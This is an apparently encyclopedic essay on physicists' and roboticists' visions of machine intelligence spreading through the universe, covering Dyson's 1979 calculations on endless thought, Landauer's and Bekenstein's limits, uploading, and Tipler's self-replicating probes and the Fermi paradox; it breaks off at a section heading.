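# Cosmological visions of machine intelligence spreading through the universe

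## The physics and the ideas about minds that these visions assume

In the last quarter of the twentieth century, a handful of physicists and roboticists tried to calculate what intelligence could do with an entire universe. Most of them came to share a picture in which machines become more intelligent than people and leave Earth. The machines build copies of themselves from the material around each star they reach and send the copies on to the next. They also turn planets and dust into computronium, which is matter arranged so that as much of it as possible computes. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, argued that life could go on thinking forever in a universe that expands and cools without end. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, argued from 1986 that infinitely many thoughts could fit into the last moments of a universe that collapses to a final state he named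 the Omega Point. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, expected robots to spread through space and convert whatever they inhabit into one vast computer network. Dyson fits the shared picture least well, because the 1979 lectures are about life in general and mention the sentient computer only as one form that life might take.

Much of this thinking is older than the computers it relies on. In 1929 the Irish crystallographer J. D. Bernal opened *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* by separating "the future of desire and the future of fate". He then proposed that people leave the planet in ships that the historian Patrick McCray (2015), in *Worldly Devils*, identifies as solar sailers. Bernal thought that space would suit mechanised bodies better than organic ones and that the result would be "virtually a new species". He gave the scheme about an even chance. According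 to the SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). In 1960 Dyson published an idea taken from that novel, that an advanced civilisation would surround its star with energy collectors and that astronomers might spot the infrared glow of their waste heat. Such a cloud is now called a Dyson swarm. The term "Omega Point" comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, who used it for the union of all consciousness in God, towards which he believed evolution was heading.

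### How a universe can end

Any plan for thinking forever has to deal with heat death, the final state in which no usable energy remains. Energy never disappears, but getting work out of it takes a difference in temperature. A steam engine runs because its boiler is hotter than its surroundings, and it would stop if the two reached the same temperature. Physicists track the loss of such differences with entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Stars burn out and hot things cool. Dyson expected even the longest-lived stars to go cold within about 10^14 years, several thousand times the present age of the universe. Like a steam engine, a thinking machine needs a source of energy and somewhere colder to dump its waste heat.

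Whether that colder place will always exist depends on how the universe develops. Until 1998 cosmologists thought this depended on the density of matter, whose gravity slows the expansion. Above a critical density of a few hydrogen atoms per cubic metre, the universe is closed, which means it has a finite size and eventually stops expanding and collapses in a Big Crunch. At or below that density it is open, which means it is infinite in space and time and expands ever more slowly. As the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas (2006) recalls in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, astronomers spent decades trying to measure the present rate of expansion and the deceleration parameter, which describes how quickly the expansion slows. A deceleration parameter above one half would have meant collapse.

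The equations for closed and open universes are almost the same. In Dyson's notation, the radius of a closed universe is R = cT₀(1 − cos ψ), where c is the speed of light, T₀ is a constant that astronomers could in principle measure, and ψ is a time coordinate that runs from 0 to 2π. The radius grows from zero, peaks at ψ = π and shrinks back to zero at ψ = 2π. Physical time, given by t = T₀(ψ − sin ψ), also ends at that point, when t = 2πT₀. Dyson took T₀ to be at least 10^10 years, so a closed universe would last at least about 60 billion years. For an open universe, the cosine becomes a hyperbolic cosine, giving R = cT₀(cosh ψ − 1), which grows without limit.

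The radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space at about 3 degrees above absolute zero today, and its temperature falls in inverse proportion to the radius R as the universe expands. Waste heat in an open universe can therefore be released into ever colder surroundings, while a closed universe heats up without limit as it collapses. Dyson summed up the usual view of human prospects as a choice between being "fried in a closed universe or frozen in an open one", and admitted to a philosophical bias in favour of the open kind. Another attraction of an open universe was that the region any observer can see keeps growing. Dyson calculated that the number of visible galaxies would eventually rise with the square of time.

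Neither model describes the universe astronomers now observe, whose expansion is speeding up. They discovered this in 1998, after Dyson and Tipler had done their main work on the subject. Whatever causes the acceleration is called dark energy, and Vaas put it at 73 percent of the total energy density, give or take 4. Its simplest form is a cosmological constant, an energy density that never changes. Because matter thins out as space grows, a cosmological constant continues to dominate once it has begun to.

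Acceleration of that kind creates an event horizon, a boundary beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer. The more familiar example is the surface of a black hole. In *The Limits of Information*, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein uses John Wheeler's phrase for it, a "one-way membrane", because light can cross inwards but never come back out. A black hole's horizon hides a small region from everyone outside it, about 3 kilometres in radius for a black hole with the mass of the Sun. The cosmic horizon surrounds each observer and hides nearly everything else, because light setting out today from a sufficiently distant galaxy will never get here. Dyson expected an observer's view of the sky to keep growing forever, which this horizon prevents.

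### What a thought costs

To work out how much thinking a star or a galaxy could support, these writers used the bit as their basic unit. A bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Bekenstein, in *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes*, estimates that all the books in the Library of Congress hold about 10^15 bits. Moravec estimates slightly fewer for the equivalent of a human brain.

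In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt of power could supply about 3 × 10^20 erasures a second. The principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before the erasure a memory cell might be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy has fallen, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much, usually through heat released into the surroundings. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012.

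*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, by Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett, states the principle more carefully. The energy requirement applies to any logically irreversible step, meaning one whose input cannot be worked out from its result. Setting an unknown number y to zero is irreversible, whereas adding x to y is reversible because subtracting x restores y. Some philosophers of physics have called the principle false, or argued that it adds nothing to the second law. Bennett denies that it is false but grants that it is in a sense a restatement of the second law, though a useful one.

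By this formula, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase about a hundred times as many bits at 3 degrees above absolute zero as at room temperature. A civilisation with a fixed store of energy can therefore do more computing if it waits for the universe to cool. It might even avoid the energy loss from erasure by computing reversibly. Bennett showed that any deterministic computation can be rewritten as a series of reversible steps, provided the computer keeps a copy of its input, and that the heat per step on suitable hardware tends to zero as the machine runs more slowly. But a mind with a finite memory that keeps taking in new information cannot keep all its inputs and will eventually have to erase something. Vaas lists this among the reasons for doubting that such a mind could have more than a finite number of thoughts.

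Dyson used the same conversion between heat and bits to assign a human being 10^23 bits, a hundred million times Moravec's number. Dyson was counting the entropy a whole human body produces during a moment of consciousness, while Moravec was estimating the storage needed to hold a mind. A person gives off about 200 watts at roughly 300 degrees above absolute zero, and Dyson took a moment of consciousness to last about a second, long enough, as Dyson put it, to say "Cogito, ergo sum". Dividing 200 joules by the Landauer energy per bit at that temperature gives close to 10^23 bits. Estimates of how many minds a galaxy could support may therefore differ greatly depending on whether they use Dyson's measure or Moravec's.

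Landauer's principle concerns the energy that computing uses up, while the Bekenstein bound is the largest amount of information that a region of given size and energy can hold. Bekenstein derived it in 1981 from a thought experiment in which a box of radius R and total energy E, including the energy equivalent of its mass, is lowered gently into a black hole. The contents disappear along with their entropy, which would break the second law of thermodynamics unless the black hole gained at least as much entropy as the box carried in. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, and the process increases that area by at least 8πGRE/c⁴, where G is Newton's constant. This minimum increase corresponds to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and Newton's constant has cancelled out. A box that held more information than this would reduce total entropy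 by entering the black hole, so Bekenstein concluded that no such box exists.

For a one-centimetre cube of ordinary material, the Bekenstein bound is about 10^38 bits. Bekenstein thought that foreseeable technology, working with single atoms, might reach 10^20. Moravec says the bound allows about a megabyte in a hydrogen atom. Using the atom's mass and radius, the formula gives just over two million bits, or slightly more than a quarter of a megabyte. Moravec does not rely on the megabyte figure, however, and later assumes only one useful bit for every hundred atoms.

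The bound is an upper limit and doesn't show how to build anything close to it. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein restricts it to complete, isolated systems whose own gravity is weak. He adds that it also applies to an entire closed universe, but is not guaranteed to hold for large parts of a universe, which are not complete systems.

### Minds as structure

The calculations about heat and storage apply to minds only with a further claim about what minds are. Dyson asked whether the basis of consciousness is "matter or structure". One way to put the question is whether a copy of a brain, with the same structure but different materials, would think it was the original person. Dyson reasoned that if consciousness depends on particular organic molecules, it can never leave flesh and blood. Life would then always need warmth, liquid water and a steady supply of energy,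 and it would have to end because a galaxy contains only so much usable energy. If structure is enough, life can move into whatever suits the conditions. Dyson mentioned a sentient computer and an interstellar cloud of dust grains, both familiar from fiction.

The view that structure is enough for a mind is called substrate independence. Dyson adopted it in the lectures as a working hypothesis and did not argue for it, saying only that he was "a philosophical optimist". The other schemes depend on it just as much, because flesh could not survive the heat of Tipler's collapsing universe, and Moravec's minds travel between machines as data.

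These visions can combine separate claims about competence, consciousness and personal identity. A machine might do everything a person does without feeling anything, and one that does feel might still not be the person whose brain it was modeled on. Machines need only competence to spread through a galaxy. Consciousness matters if their spread is to count as a continuation of life, and personal identity matters to people who hope to become those machines themselves.

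To go along, a person would have to become an upload, a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. (Moravec and Tipler call the process "downloading".) Moravec imagines a brain that begins to fail. Electronics that work at least as well replace the failing tissue little by little until none is left, "but our thoughts and awareness continue". The argument is persuasive because no single replacement looks like a death. Moravec also assumes that a part that does the same job preserves awareness as well as behaviour, which a sceptic would deny.

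Moravec's essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* goes well beyond what Dyson's hypothesis would support. In it, a wearable computer observes its owner for years, perhaps monitoring brainwaves too, and learns to imitate the owner well enough to fool friends on the phone. When the owner dies, the computer moves into a mechanical body and takes over the owner's life. But the computer has learned to reproduce behaviour, and someone could believe that only structure matters to a mind and still doubt that the imitation has the right structure.

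Once a mind runs on hardware, its speed is a matter of choice, so these writers use subjective time, which is measured in thoughts or computations instead of seconds. In Moravec's example, a mind on very fast hardware lives through a year of thinking in one second, and a mind in passive storage for a thousand years notices nothing. Dyson and Tipler both define living forever as having an infinite number of thoughts. A mind might not achieve this even in an infinite number of years if its thinking slows down too quickly, and Tipler hoped a mind could do so in a finite number of years.

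Machine succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the leading form of intelligence, does not depend on uploads. Moravec considered biological humans ill-equipped for the universe and wrote of the machines that "space will be theirs". Uploaded people could join them, but they would have to compete for memory and computing time with programs unburdened by a human body, real or simulated. Moravec expected many to discard their simulated bodies to keep up, and then to replace their habits of thought piece by piece. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

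## Dyson's calculation that thought could continue forever (1979)

In 1977 the physicist Steven Weinberg published *The First Three Minutes*, a popular book about the early universe, and wrote near its end, "The more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." The science writer John Horgan, in *Scientific Rebel Freeman Dyson Dies*, says this remark provoked Dyson into studying the far future. Dyson noticed that Weinberg had given 150 pages to the first three minutes and five to the future. He replied in four lectures at New York University in autumn 1978, which *Reviews of Modern Physics* published in July 1979.

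Dyson complained that physicists were still faintly embarrassed to study the end of the universe. He could find very few papers on it, all written in "an apologetic or jocular style". Physicists had also neglected the beginning of the universe until 1965, when radio astronomers detected the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Dyson wanted eschatology, the study of the end of the universe, to become a respectable science too. He thought nobody could calculate the long-range future without including life, because intelligent beings might change what happens, and that this meant considering what such beings would want. The biologist Jacques Monod had called any mixing of knowledge with values "unlawful, forbidden", but Dyson said he would mix them anyway. Two decades later, in *Life in the Universe*, NASA Goddard's summary of a talk, he said his 1979 paper contained "a lot of unbridled speculation".

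### The setting: an open universe over very long times

Dyson first worked out what would happen to lifeless matter in an open universe. Passing stars would pull planets away from their suns within about 10^15 years, and most stars would escape from their galaxies by about 10^19 years. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would evaporate in 10^64 years. After 10^65 years even rock would behave like a liquid, because its atoms occasionally slip past one another by quantum tunnelling. After 10^1500 years, nuclear reactions that also depend on tunnelling would have turned all ordinary matter into iron. Dyson estimated that the iron would collapse into black holes or neutron stars after somewhere between 10^(10^26) and 10^(10^76) years. He concluded that something would always still be happening and that "history has no end".

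This forecast assumes that the laws of physics never change, that physicists already know the relevant ones, and that protons last forever. Dyson called whether protons decay the most serious uncertainty about the fate of the universe, and he assumed they do not "on grounds of simplicity". Before the paper went to press, he added a note about a spate of new theories in which protons decay. If those theories are right, all matter eventually dissolves into radiation, and no society made of matter can last forever.

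### How a mind would slow down in the cold

Dyson's working hypothesis was that a mind depends only on structure. To calculate anything from this, he needed a rule for how the same mind would run at a different temperature, which he called the biological scaling hypothesis. Suppose someone copies a creature quantum state by quantum state, multiplying every energy in it and the temperature of its surroundings by the same factor λ. According to the hypothesis, the copy is alive, has the same experiences, and does everything at λ times the original speed. A copy of a person built for 3 degrees above absolute zero instead of 300 would take a hundred seconds to think what the original thinks in one.

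In symbols, the rule is H_c = λUHU⁻¹. H is the creature's Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that determines a system's energies and how it changes over time, and U matches the states of the original to those of the copy. The rule is plausible because the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, links energy and time. If every energy in a system is a hundred times smaller, the same sequence of states unfolds a hundred times more slowly. The random jostling caused by heat weakens by the same factor, so the ratio of the creature's internal signals to noise stays the same. In *Survival in an older and colder universe*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, Dyson argued that life depends on this ratio and not on absolute quantities of energy, and that a cold universe is therefore more favourable to life.

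Dyson's hypothesis compares separate creatures, each built for its own temperature. It does not apply to a single animal being chilled, such as a lizard, whose metabolism slows exponentially as it cools. Dyson admitted that no experiment could yet test the hypothesis. A more awkward problem is that chemical bonds have fixed strengths. Nobody could make the 3-degree person by assembling the same atoms in the same way as in a human body, because the copy's internal energies would have to be a hundred times weaker. The hypothesis predicts how such a creature would behave if it existed, but leaves open whether anything in nature could serve as its parts.

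Dyson drew two consequences, the first of which is a formula for subjective time, u(t) = f∫θ(t′)dt′, where θ is the creature's temperature and the integral adds up that temperature over the time elapsed. The constant f is 1/300 per degree per second, which gives a person at about 300 degrees one moment of consciousness each second. The physicists Freese and Kinney reach the same formula in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* by counting computations. The uncertainty principle implies that a change of state at temperature T takes at least roughly ħ/kT, so the maximum number of steps per second is proportional to temperature.

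The other consequence is that each creature has a fixed complexity Q, the entropy it produces per moment of consciousness. Q is about 10^23 bits for one person. For the whole human species Dyson used 10^33 bits, ten billion times as much. This figure therefore includes the heat of human bodies but not what their machines and industries consume.

Combining the two gives the power that a creature or a society uses:

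m = kfQθ²

One factor of θ comes from Landauer's principle, and the other comes from warmer creatures living faster. A society that halves its temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy.

This seems to imply that a finite store of energy could support infinitely many thoughts. If a society's temperature falls as t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe, its rate of thinking also falls as t^(−α), and the total number of thoughts is infinite as long as α is no greater than 1. Its power use falls as t^(−2α), so the total energy it uses is finite as long as α is greater than 1/2. Freese and Kinney point out that any exponent between 1/2 and 1 appears to satisfy both conditions. A society cannot usefully be colder than the background radiation, but in Dyson's open universe the temperature of that radiation eventually falls as 1/t, which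 is fast enough.

### The obstacle: getting rid of heat

A society also has to dispose of its waste heat, and in empty space it can do so only by radiating it away. Dyson showed that N electrons at temperature θ can radiate no more than

I = 2γ(Ne²/mħ²c³)(kθ)³

where γ is about 1.42, e is the charge of an electron and m in this formula is its mass. He could not find this limit in the textbooks and proved it himself. Physicists usually expect radiated power to follow the fourth power of temperature, but that law applies to opaque bodies. Dyson's limit applies to a radiator so thin that light from every part of it gets out.

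Continuous life is impossible in the long run because, as a society cools, the heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, while the heat it can radiate falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, it produces more heat than it can radiate. That minimum temperature is proportional to Q/N, where Q is the society's complexity and N is the number of electrons it has to radiate with.

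Dyson gave the minimum temperature as (Q/N) × 10^−12 degrees, but his formula gives about (Q/N) × 10^−2, so he seems to have been off by a factor of ten billion. For humanity's 10^33 bits and the 10^42 electrons in the Earth's biosphere, the correction raises the minimum from 10^−21 degrees to about 10^−11. This doesn't undermine the argument, which depends only on the minimum being above zero.

Life at the minimum would be extremely slow and use extremely little power. By the corrected formula, one moment of consciousness would last about 1.3 million years, and the whole human species would run on about 2 × 10^−15 watts. But because the power would never fall any further, a finite store of energy would eventually run out. The energy that the Sun radiates in a few hours would last such a society about 10^38 years. More electrons would lower the minimum, but a society with finite resources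 can collect only a finite number. It could also reduce its complexity, but not indefinitely, since a system with one bit of complexity is "probably not living", as the physicists Krauss and Starkman observe in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*.

### Hibernation

Dyson's solution was to let the society sleep. During sleep, its radiator stays at temperature θ and keeps shedding heat, but the sleepers are much colder and their metabolism almost stops. If the society is awake for a fraction g of the time, subjective time becomes f∫gθdt, average power becomes kfQgθ², and the minimum temperature is multiplied by g. If the society reduces g in proportion to its temperature, its average heat production falls with the cube of the temperature, as does the amount of heat it can radiate, so it can keep cooling forever.

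To show that this could work, Dyson set g = θ/θ₀ = (t/t₀)^(−α), where θ₀ is the present temperature of life, about 300 degrees, and t₀ is the present age of the universe, which he took as about 10^10 years. The cold and the sleep both slow thinking, so its average rate falls as t^(−2α), while average power falls as t^(−3α).

Both conditions depend on how fast a quantity shrinks over time. If it falls faster than 1/t, its total over infinite time is finite, but if it falls as 1/t or more slowly, the total grows without limit. The total energy is therefore finite only if 3α is greater than 1, or α > 1/3. The number of thoughts is infinite only if 2α is no greater than 1, or α ≤ 1/2. Dyson excluded 1/2 itself, where subjective time still grows without limit but only logarithmically. With α = 1/4, the society would eventually exhaust any store of energy. With α = 3/5, it would have energy left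 over but only a finite number of thoughts.

Dyson chose 3/8, which lies between the limits. Subjective time is then

u(t) = A(t/t₀)^(1/4)

where A is about 10^18 moments. It grows forever, though the universe has to become sixteen times older for it to double. Average power falls as t^(−9/8), only slightly faster than 1/t, and that slight difference keeps the total energy finite.

When the universe is 10^14 years old and the last stars have gone cold, this society has a temperature of about 9.5 kelvin and is awake 3 percent of the time. On average it thinks a thousand times more slowly than at the start and uses about one thirty-thousandth of the power. By 10^65 years, when rock flows like a liquid, a moment of consciousness takes about 13 trillion years, and the society has one roughly every 6 × 10^33 years. It needs an alarm clock to wake it on time after each sleep, and Krauss and Starkman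 later objected that any such clock needs power and must eventually fail.

The total energy required is modest. From now to eternity, the society would use as much energy as it would by running at its present rate for 8t₀, or 80 billion years. For a society as complex as the human species, Dyson gave the total as 6 × 10^37 erg (6 × 10^30 joules), "about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours". At its present output of 3.8 × 10^33 erg a second, the Sun radiates that much in a little under four and a half hours. Dyson's formula without intermediate rounding gives about 10^38 erg, or seven and a half hours of sunlight, which may explain his figure of eight hours. A factor of two hardly affects the conclusion, since he estimated that the energy of one galaxy could support a society 10^24 times as complex as ours forever.

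Dyson showed that the known laws of thermodynamics do not rule out endless thought in an open universe, provided that the scaling hypothesis holds at every temperature, however low. He did not know what such a life form would be like, or whether anything could work as a muscle, nerve or brain in such cold.

### Memory and company

An infinite series of thoughts could still repeat the same few. Dyson wanted his immortals to have a memory that never stops growing, because living forever seemed to him hardly worthwhile if they had to erase their own origins to make room for new experiences. Digital memory cannot grow forever in a society with finite resources, because its capacity depends on the number of atoms available to build it.

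Dyson therefore turned to analog memory, which stores information in a quantity that varies continuously. His example was the angle between two stars. If a society can measure that angle to more and more binary digits as the universe expands, the same two stars hold more and more information. In *Scientific Eschatology*, the physicists Noyes and Lindesay explain that this capacity need have no upper limit because, although the society's energy is finite, the volume it spreads through keeps growing, and so can the number of states available to it.

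However, the number of digits increases only as log t. Each doubling of the universe's age adds a fixed amount to the memory but increases the elapsed subjective time by about 19 percent, so the society would remember a smaller and smaller share of its life. Dyson accepted that this would severely limit how fast the society could acquire permanent knowledge. He did not explain how anyone would write to such a memory, which in his example would presumably mean moving the stars.

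In the last lecture he considered whether distant societies could stay in touch by radio. As the universe expands, two societies drift apart and the signals between them become fainter. This is offset because longer radio waves take less energy per photon, and a receiver tuned to a narrower band of frequencies catches photons over a larger effective area. The information that a given amount of energy can deliver therefore does not fall with time. The background noise also fades.

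Dyson supposed that the sender transmits only occasionally at first and gradually works up to transmitting all the time. The number of bits received then grows without limit, though extremely slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of time. The total energy needed is finite. If the transmitter and the receiver each contain a kilogram of electrons, roughly the number in a few tonnes of ordinary matter, a permanent channel takes about 10^9 watt-years, a large power station's output for a year. Dyson calculated that one star like the Sun could power permanent channels to all 10^22 stars within a redshift of about 1.7, meaning those whose light arrives stretched to no more than 2.7 times its original wavelength. The energy needed rises exponentially with distance, so societies much farther apart would have to pass messages through others in between.

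At the start of the lectures, Dyson listed his questions and answered "a yes" on survival but only "a maybe" on communication. He had not tried to design a transmitter or a receiver.

### Why a collapsing universe fails

The same formulas imply that a society in a closed universe would need infinite energy to survive until the final collapse, yet would experience only a finite subjective time. If τ is the time left before the collapse, the background temperature near the end rises as τ^(−2/3). A society that stays about as hot as its surroundings thinks faster and faster, but too little time remains for it to have infinitely many thoughts. Its power use rises as τ^(−4/3), so the total energy it needs is infinite.

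A society could also run hotter than its surroundings. If its temperature rises at least as fast as 1/τ, its subjective time becomes infinite, but so does the energy required. Dyson concluded that biological clocks "can never speed up fast enough" to fit an infinite subjective time into a finite universe. His equations support the slightly weaker claim that no finite supply of energy would be enough. Tipler later relied on this difference when he argued, in Vaas's summary, that a civilisation could manipulate the collapse itself to get the energy it needs.

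Dyson said that closed universes gave him claustrophobia. He wondered whether intelligent beings could break one open by moving energy around on a cosmic scale, so that part of it kept expanding, and noted that there would be about 10^10 years to study the question. In a 1998 interview with Web of Stories, he welcomed observations that seemed to favour an open universe as "good news if you want to survive for ever". Astronomers discovered that year that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

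### What kind of body

Machines play a small part in Dyson's calculation. He suggested two bodies for life in the far future, a sentient computer from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and an interstellar cloud from Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. Because he tentatively accepted both, Noyes and Lindesay place him among believers in "strong AI", the view that a computer could really have a mind. His formulas contain only temperature, complexity and a number of electrons, so they treat the two bodies alike.

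Dyson himself preferred the cloud, partly because solid objects may eventually collapse into black holes. How long this takes depends on the smallest mass a black hole can have, which nobody knew. On the value Dyson thought most likely, human-sized objects will all eventually collapse, while dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across last forever. A body made of separate grains, held together by electric and magnetic forces, would then outlast any solid computer. According to Monte Davis's *Freeman Dyson on the Future of the Universe*, Dyson told the journalist in 1978 that the grains would probably be iron and that he hadn't "the faintest idea" what would replace a muscle or a nerve.

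He expected life to reach such a form by evolving over billions of years. Evolution had taken less than 10^10 years to get from slime to human beings, and he thought another 10^10 could bring changes just as large. The paper never describes machines competing with people or taking over from them. Horgan reports that Dyson did not expect artificial intelligence to replace organic intelligence soon, although he thought mind might one day spread through the whole universe. When Dyson was 74, the writer Stewart Brand described to him the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity, a point beyond which accelerating technology makes the future unpredictable. Brand asked whether any of it resonated. Dyson replied "Not at all" and said that the people who talked about such things "vastly overestimate their own importance".

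By the time of *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson preferred analog life to digital life on principle. Given a choice between silicon chips and a black cloud, he wrote, he would "go for the black cloud every time". His dispute with Krauss and Starkman had persuaded him that digital life cannot last forever, while analog life still might. He also had no desire to become an upload, as Moravec proposed, because a brain that is partly analog might lose some of its finer feelings in the process.

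## Self-replicating probes and the missing evidence of others (1980 onwards)

Dyson's lectures dealt with how long intelligence could last. In 1980, the year after they appeared in print, Tipler considered how fast it could spread and concluded from the answer that no other intelligent beings exist. His paper, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, relied on the universal constructor, an idea that the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in the late 1940s. Such a machine could build any device, including a copy of itself, if it had the materials and a set of instructions. Von Neumann had shown that this is possible in theory. Tipler proposed putting a universal constructor on a spacecraft to make a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe.

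### How probes would fill a galaxy

A probe arrives at a star and looks for asteroids or small moons to mine. It refines the material, builds copies of itself and launches them towards neighbouring stars, where they do the same. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that asteroids could supply all the raw materials, including metals, ceramics and the ingredients of plastics. He also describes the first detailed design, which Robert Freitas published in 1980. Its payload, a 450-tonne robotic factory with mining machines, chemical processors and assembly robots, would grow to full capacity after landing.

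If each probe builds two copies and keeps working, the number of probes triples with every generation. Ellery calculates that 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, more than one for every star in the Milky Way. A galaxy with ten times as many stars would need only about two more generations.

Distance matters much more. If neighbouring stars are ten light years apart, 24 hops take a probe only 240 light years from home, and the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Crossing it takes 10,000 hops, however many probes take part. The total time is

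T = D/v + (D/d)τ

where D is the width of the Galaxy, v is the speed of a probe, d is the length of a hop and τ is the time a probe needs to build and launch its copies. With hops of ten light years, the formula gives these crossing times:

| Speed of the probe | Time for one hop | Crossing time with 5-year stops | Crossing time with 1,000-year stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km per second | 30,000 years | 300 million years | 310 million years |
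| 10% of light speed | 100 years | 1.05 million years | 11 million years |
| 90% of light speed | 11 years | 160,000 years | 10 million years |

Slow probes spend nearly all their time travelling, so the time they take to copy themselves has little effect on how quickly they spread. For fast probes, copying time can matter more than speed.

Tipler estimated in 1980 that probes using "present-day rocket technology" could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, which agrees with the first row of the table. He thought the project would cost less than running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years, because the senders would pay only for the first probes.

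Tipler later envisioned much faster expansion. In *From 2100 to the End of Time*, he imagines probes weighing no more than a kilogram that carry artificial intelligences and uploads at 90 percent of light speed. They settle the Milky Way in less than a million years, which would allow about 90 years at each stop, and finish settling the Virgo Cluster of galaxies roughly 100 million years later. He thinks people who have not become uploads are very unlikely ever to travel between the stars.

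Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, gives another estimate of how long present-day rockets would take to cross the Galaxy, 100 million years. This is inconsistent with his statement that such a rocket would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. At that speed, crossing the Galaxy would take about 900 million years. The error does little harm to his argument, since the Galaxy is about ten billion years old.

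The small size of the later probes is harder to accept. Tipler says a few kilograms of matter and antimatter, annihilating each other in the engine, would be enough fuel. Even a perfect rocket of this kind would need about 3.4 kilograms of fuel to bring a one-kilogram probe to 90 percent of light speed, and about 18 kilograms if it also had to stop. Tipler may be right that a few grams of quantum computer could hold a simulated city, but he doesn't explain how a kilogram of hardware would start mining an asteroid, a job for which Freitas had allowed 450,000 times as much mass.

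### Tipler's conclusion and the replies

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" Writers now call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, but the argument that aliens do not exist because they are not here comes from Michael Hart, who published it in 1975. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, Hart calculated that ships travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or two million if each colony needed time to establish itself. Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with machines, which made crossing the Galaxy look far cheaper.

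Most stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so Tipler reasoned that most intelligent species would have had a head start of billions of years on us. Only one of them needed to launch a single successful probe, and almost any motive would be enough, including a wish to talk. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he suggested that a probe could put a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles long into orbit around an inhabited planet. He argued that "if they existed, they'd be here", and concluded from their absence that we are alone in the Galaxy and its neighbourhood. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he ended the following year's NASA funding for radio searches.

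In March 1982 Physics Today printed letters from scientists who disagreed, under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. The radio astronomer Frank Drake objected to "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He estimated that a probe would weigh at least hundreds of tonnes, and that sending one at a tenth of light speed would take about 10^22 joules, as much energy as the United States produced in a century. He thought a civilisation that rich would sooner improve its own planets. Even at 90 percent of light speed, Tipler's kilogram probe would have only about a ten-thousandth of the kinetic energy in Drake's example. The astrophysicist Jonathan Katz disputed the assumption that anyone can build machines "capable of turning rocks into rockets". The only self-reproducing machines we know of are living things, and Katz saw no evidence that simpler ones could work.

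The best-known reply came in 1983 from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who called Tipler's position "solipsist". They thought it broke with the Copernican principle that our place in the universe is not special. According to Centauri Dreams, they also argued that no one would build self-replicating probes because, like viruses, the probes would endanger their makers and every species they met. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* quotes them as insisting that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence".

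The appeal to the Copernican principle proves little, because nobody knows how often life or intelligence arises. Ellery uses the same principle against Sagan, arguing that if humans are typical and are now developing self-replicating machines, other technological species would have developed them too, and we should see the results.

The danger of such probes is a good reason not to build them, but it explains the silence only if it persuades almost every civilisation. Tipler answered that we have no more control over our biological descendants than over intelligent machines, and that neither will be *Homo sapiens* in the far future. He was in effect treating machine succession as another step in evolution. A species that disliked being replaced would still have a reason not to launch probes.

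Ellery thinks engineers could make the probes safe by giving them programs they cannot rewrite, codes that correct copying errors and a limit on the number of copies. He adds that harmful mutations would have little chance to build up in the 24 generations needed to fill the Galaxy. This last point is wrong if probes travel from star to neighbouring star. A line of descent that crosses the Galaxy in ten-light-year hops goes through 10,000 rounds of copying, so the safeguards would have to work for far more generations than he suggests.

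Sagan and Newman's remark about absence of evidence has held up best. Freitas, who had designed the 450-tonne factory, agreed with them about Tipler's inference, calling it a "sophism" in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). His own telescope searches of the gravitationally stable points near the Earth and Moon had found nothing, but most of the Solar System remains unexamined. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon in half-metre detail, and no one has found an artefact. Centauri Dreams suggests searching the images again with AI models that have already picked out debris from human missions. Finding human-sized objects on the 10,000 or so most promising asteroids would require images about five times sharper than the lunar ones.

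A small or dead probe could therefore be here without our knowing. But we would have noticed the machines Tipler and Moravec had in mind, because they take planets apart for raw material.

### Where the improbable step might be

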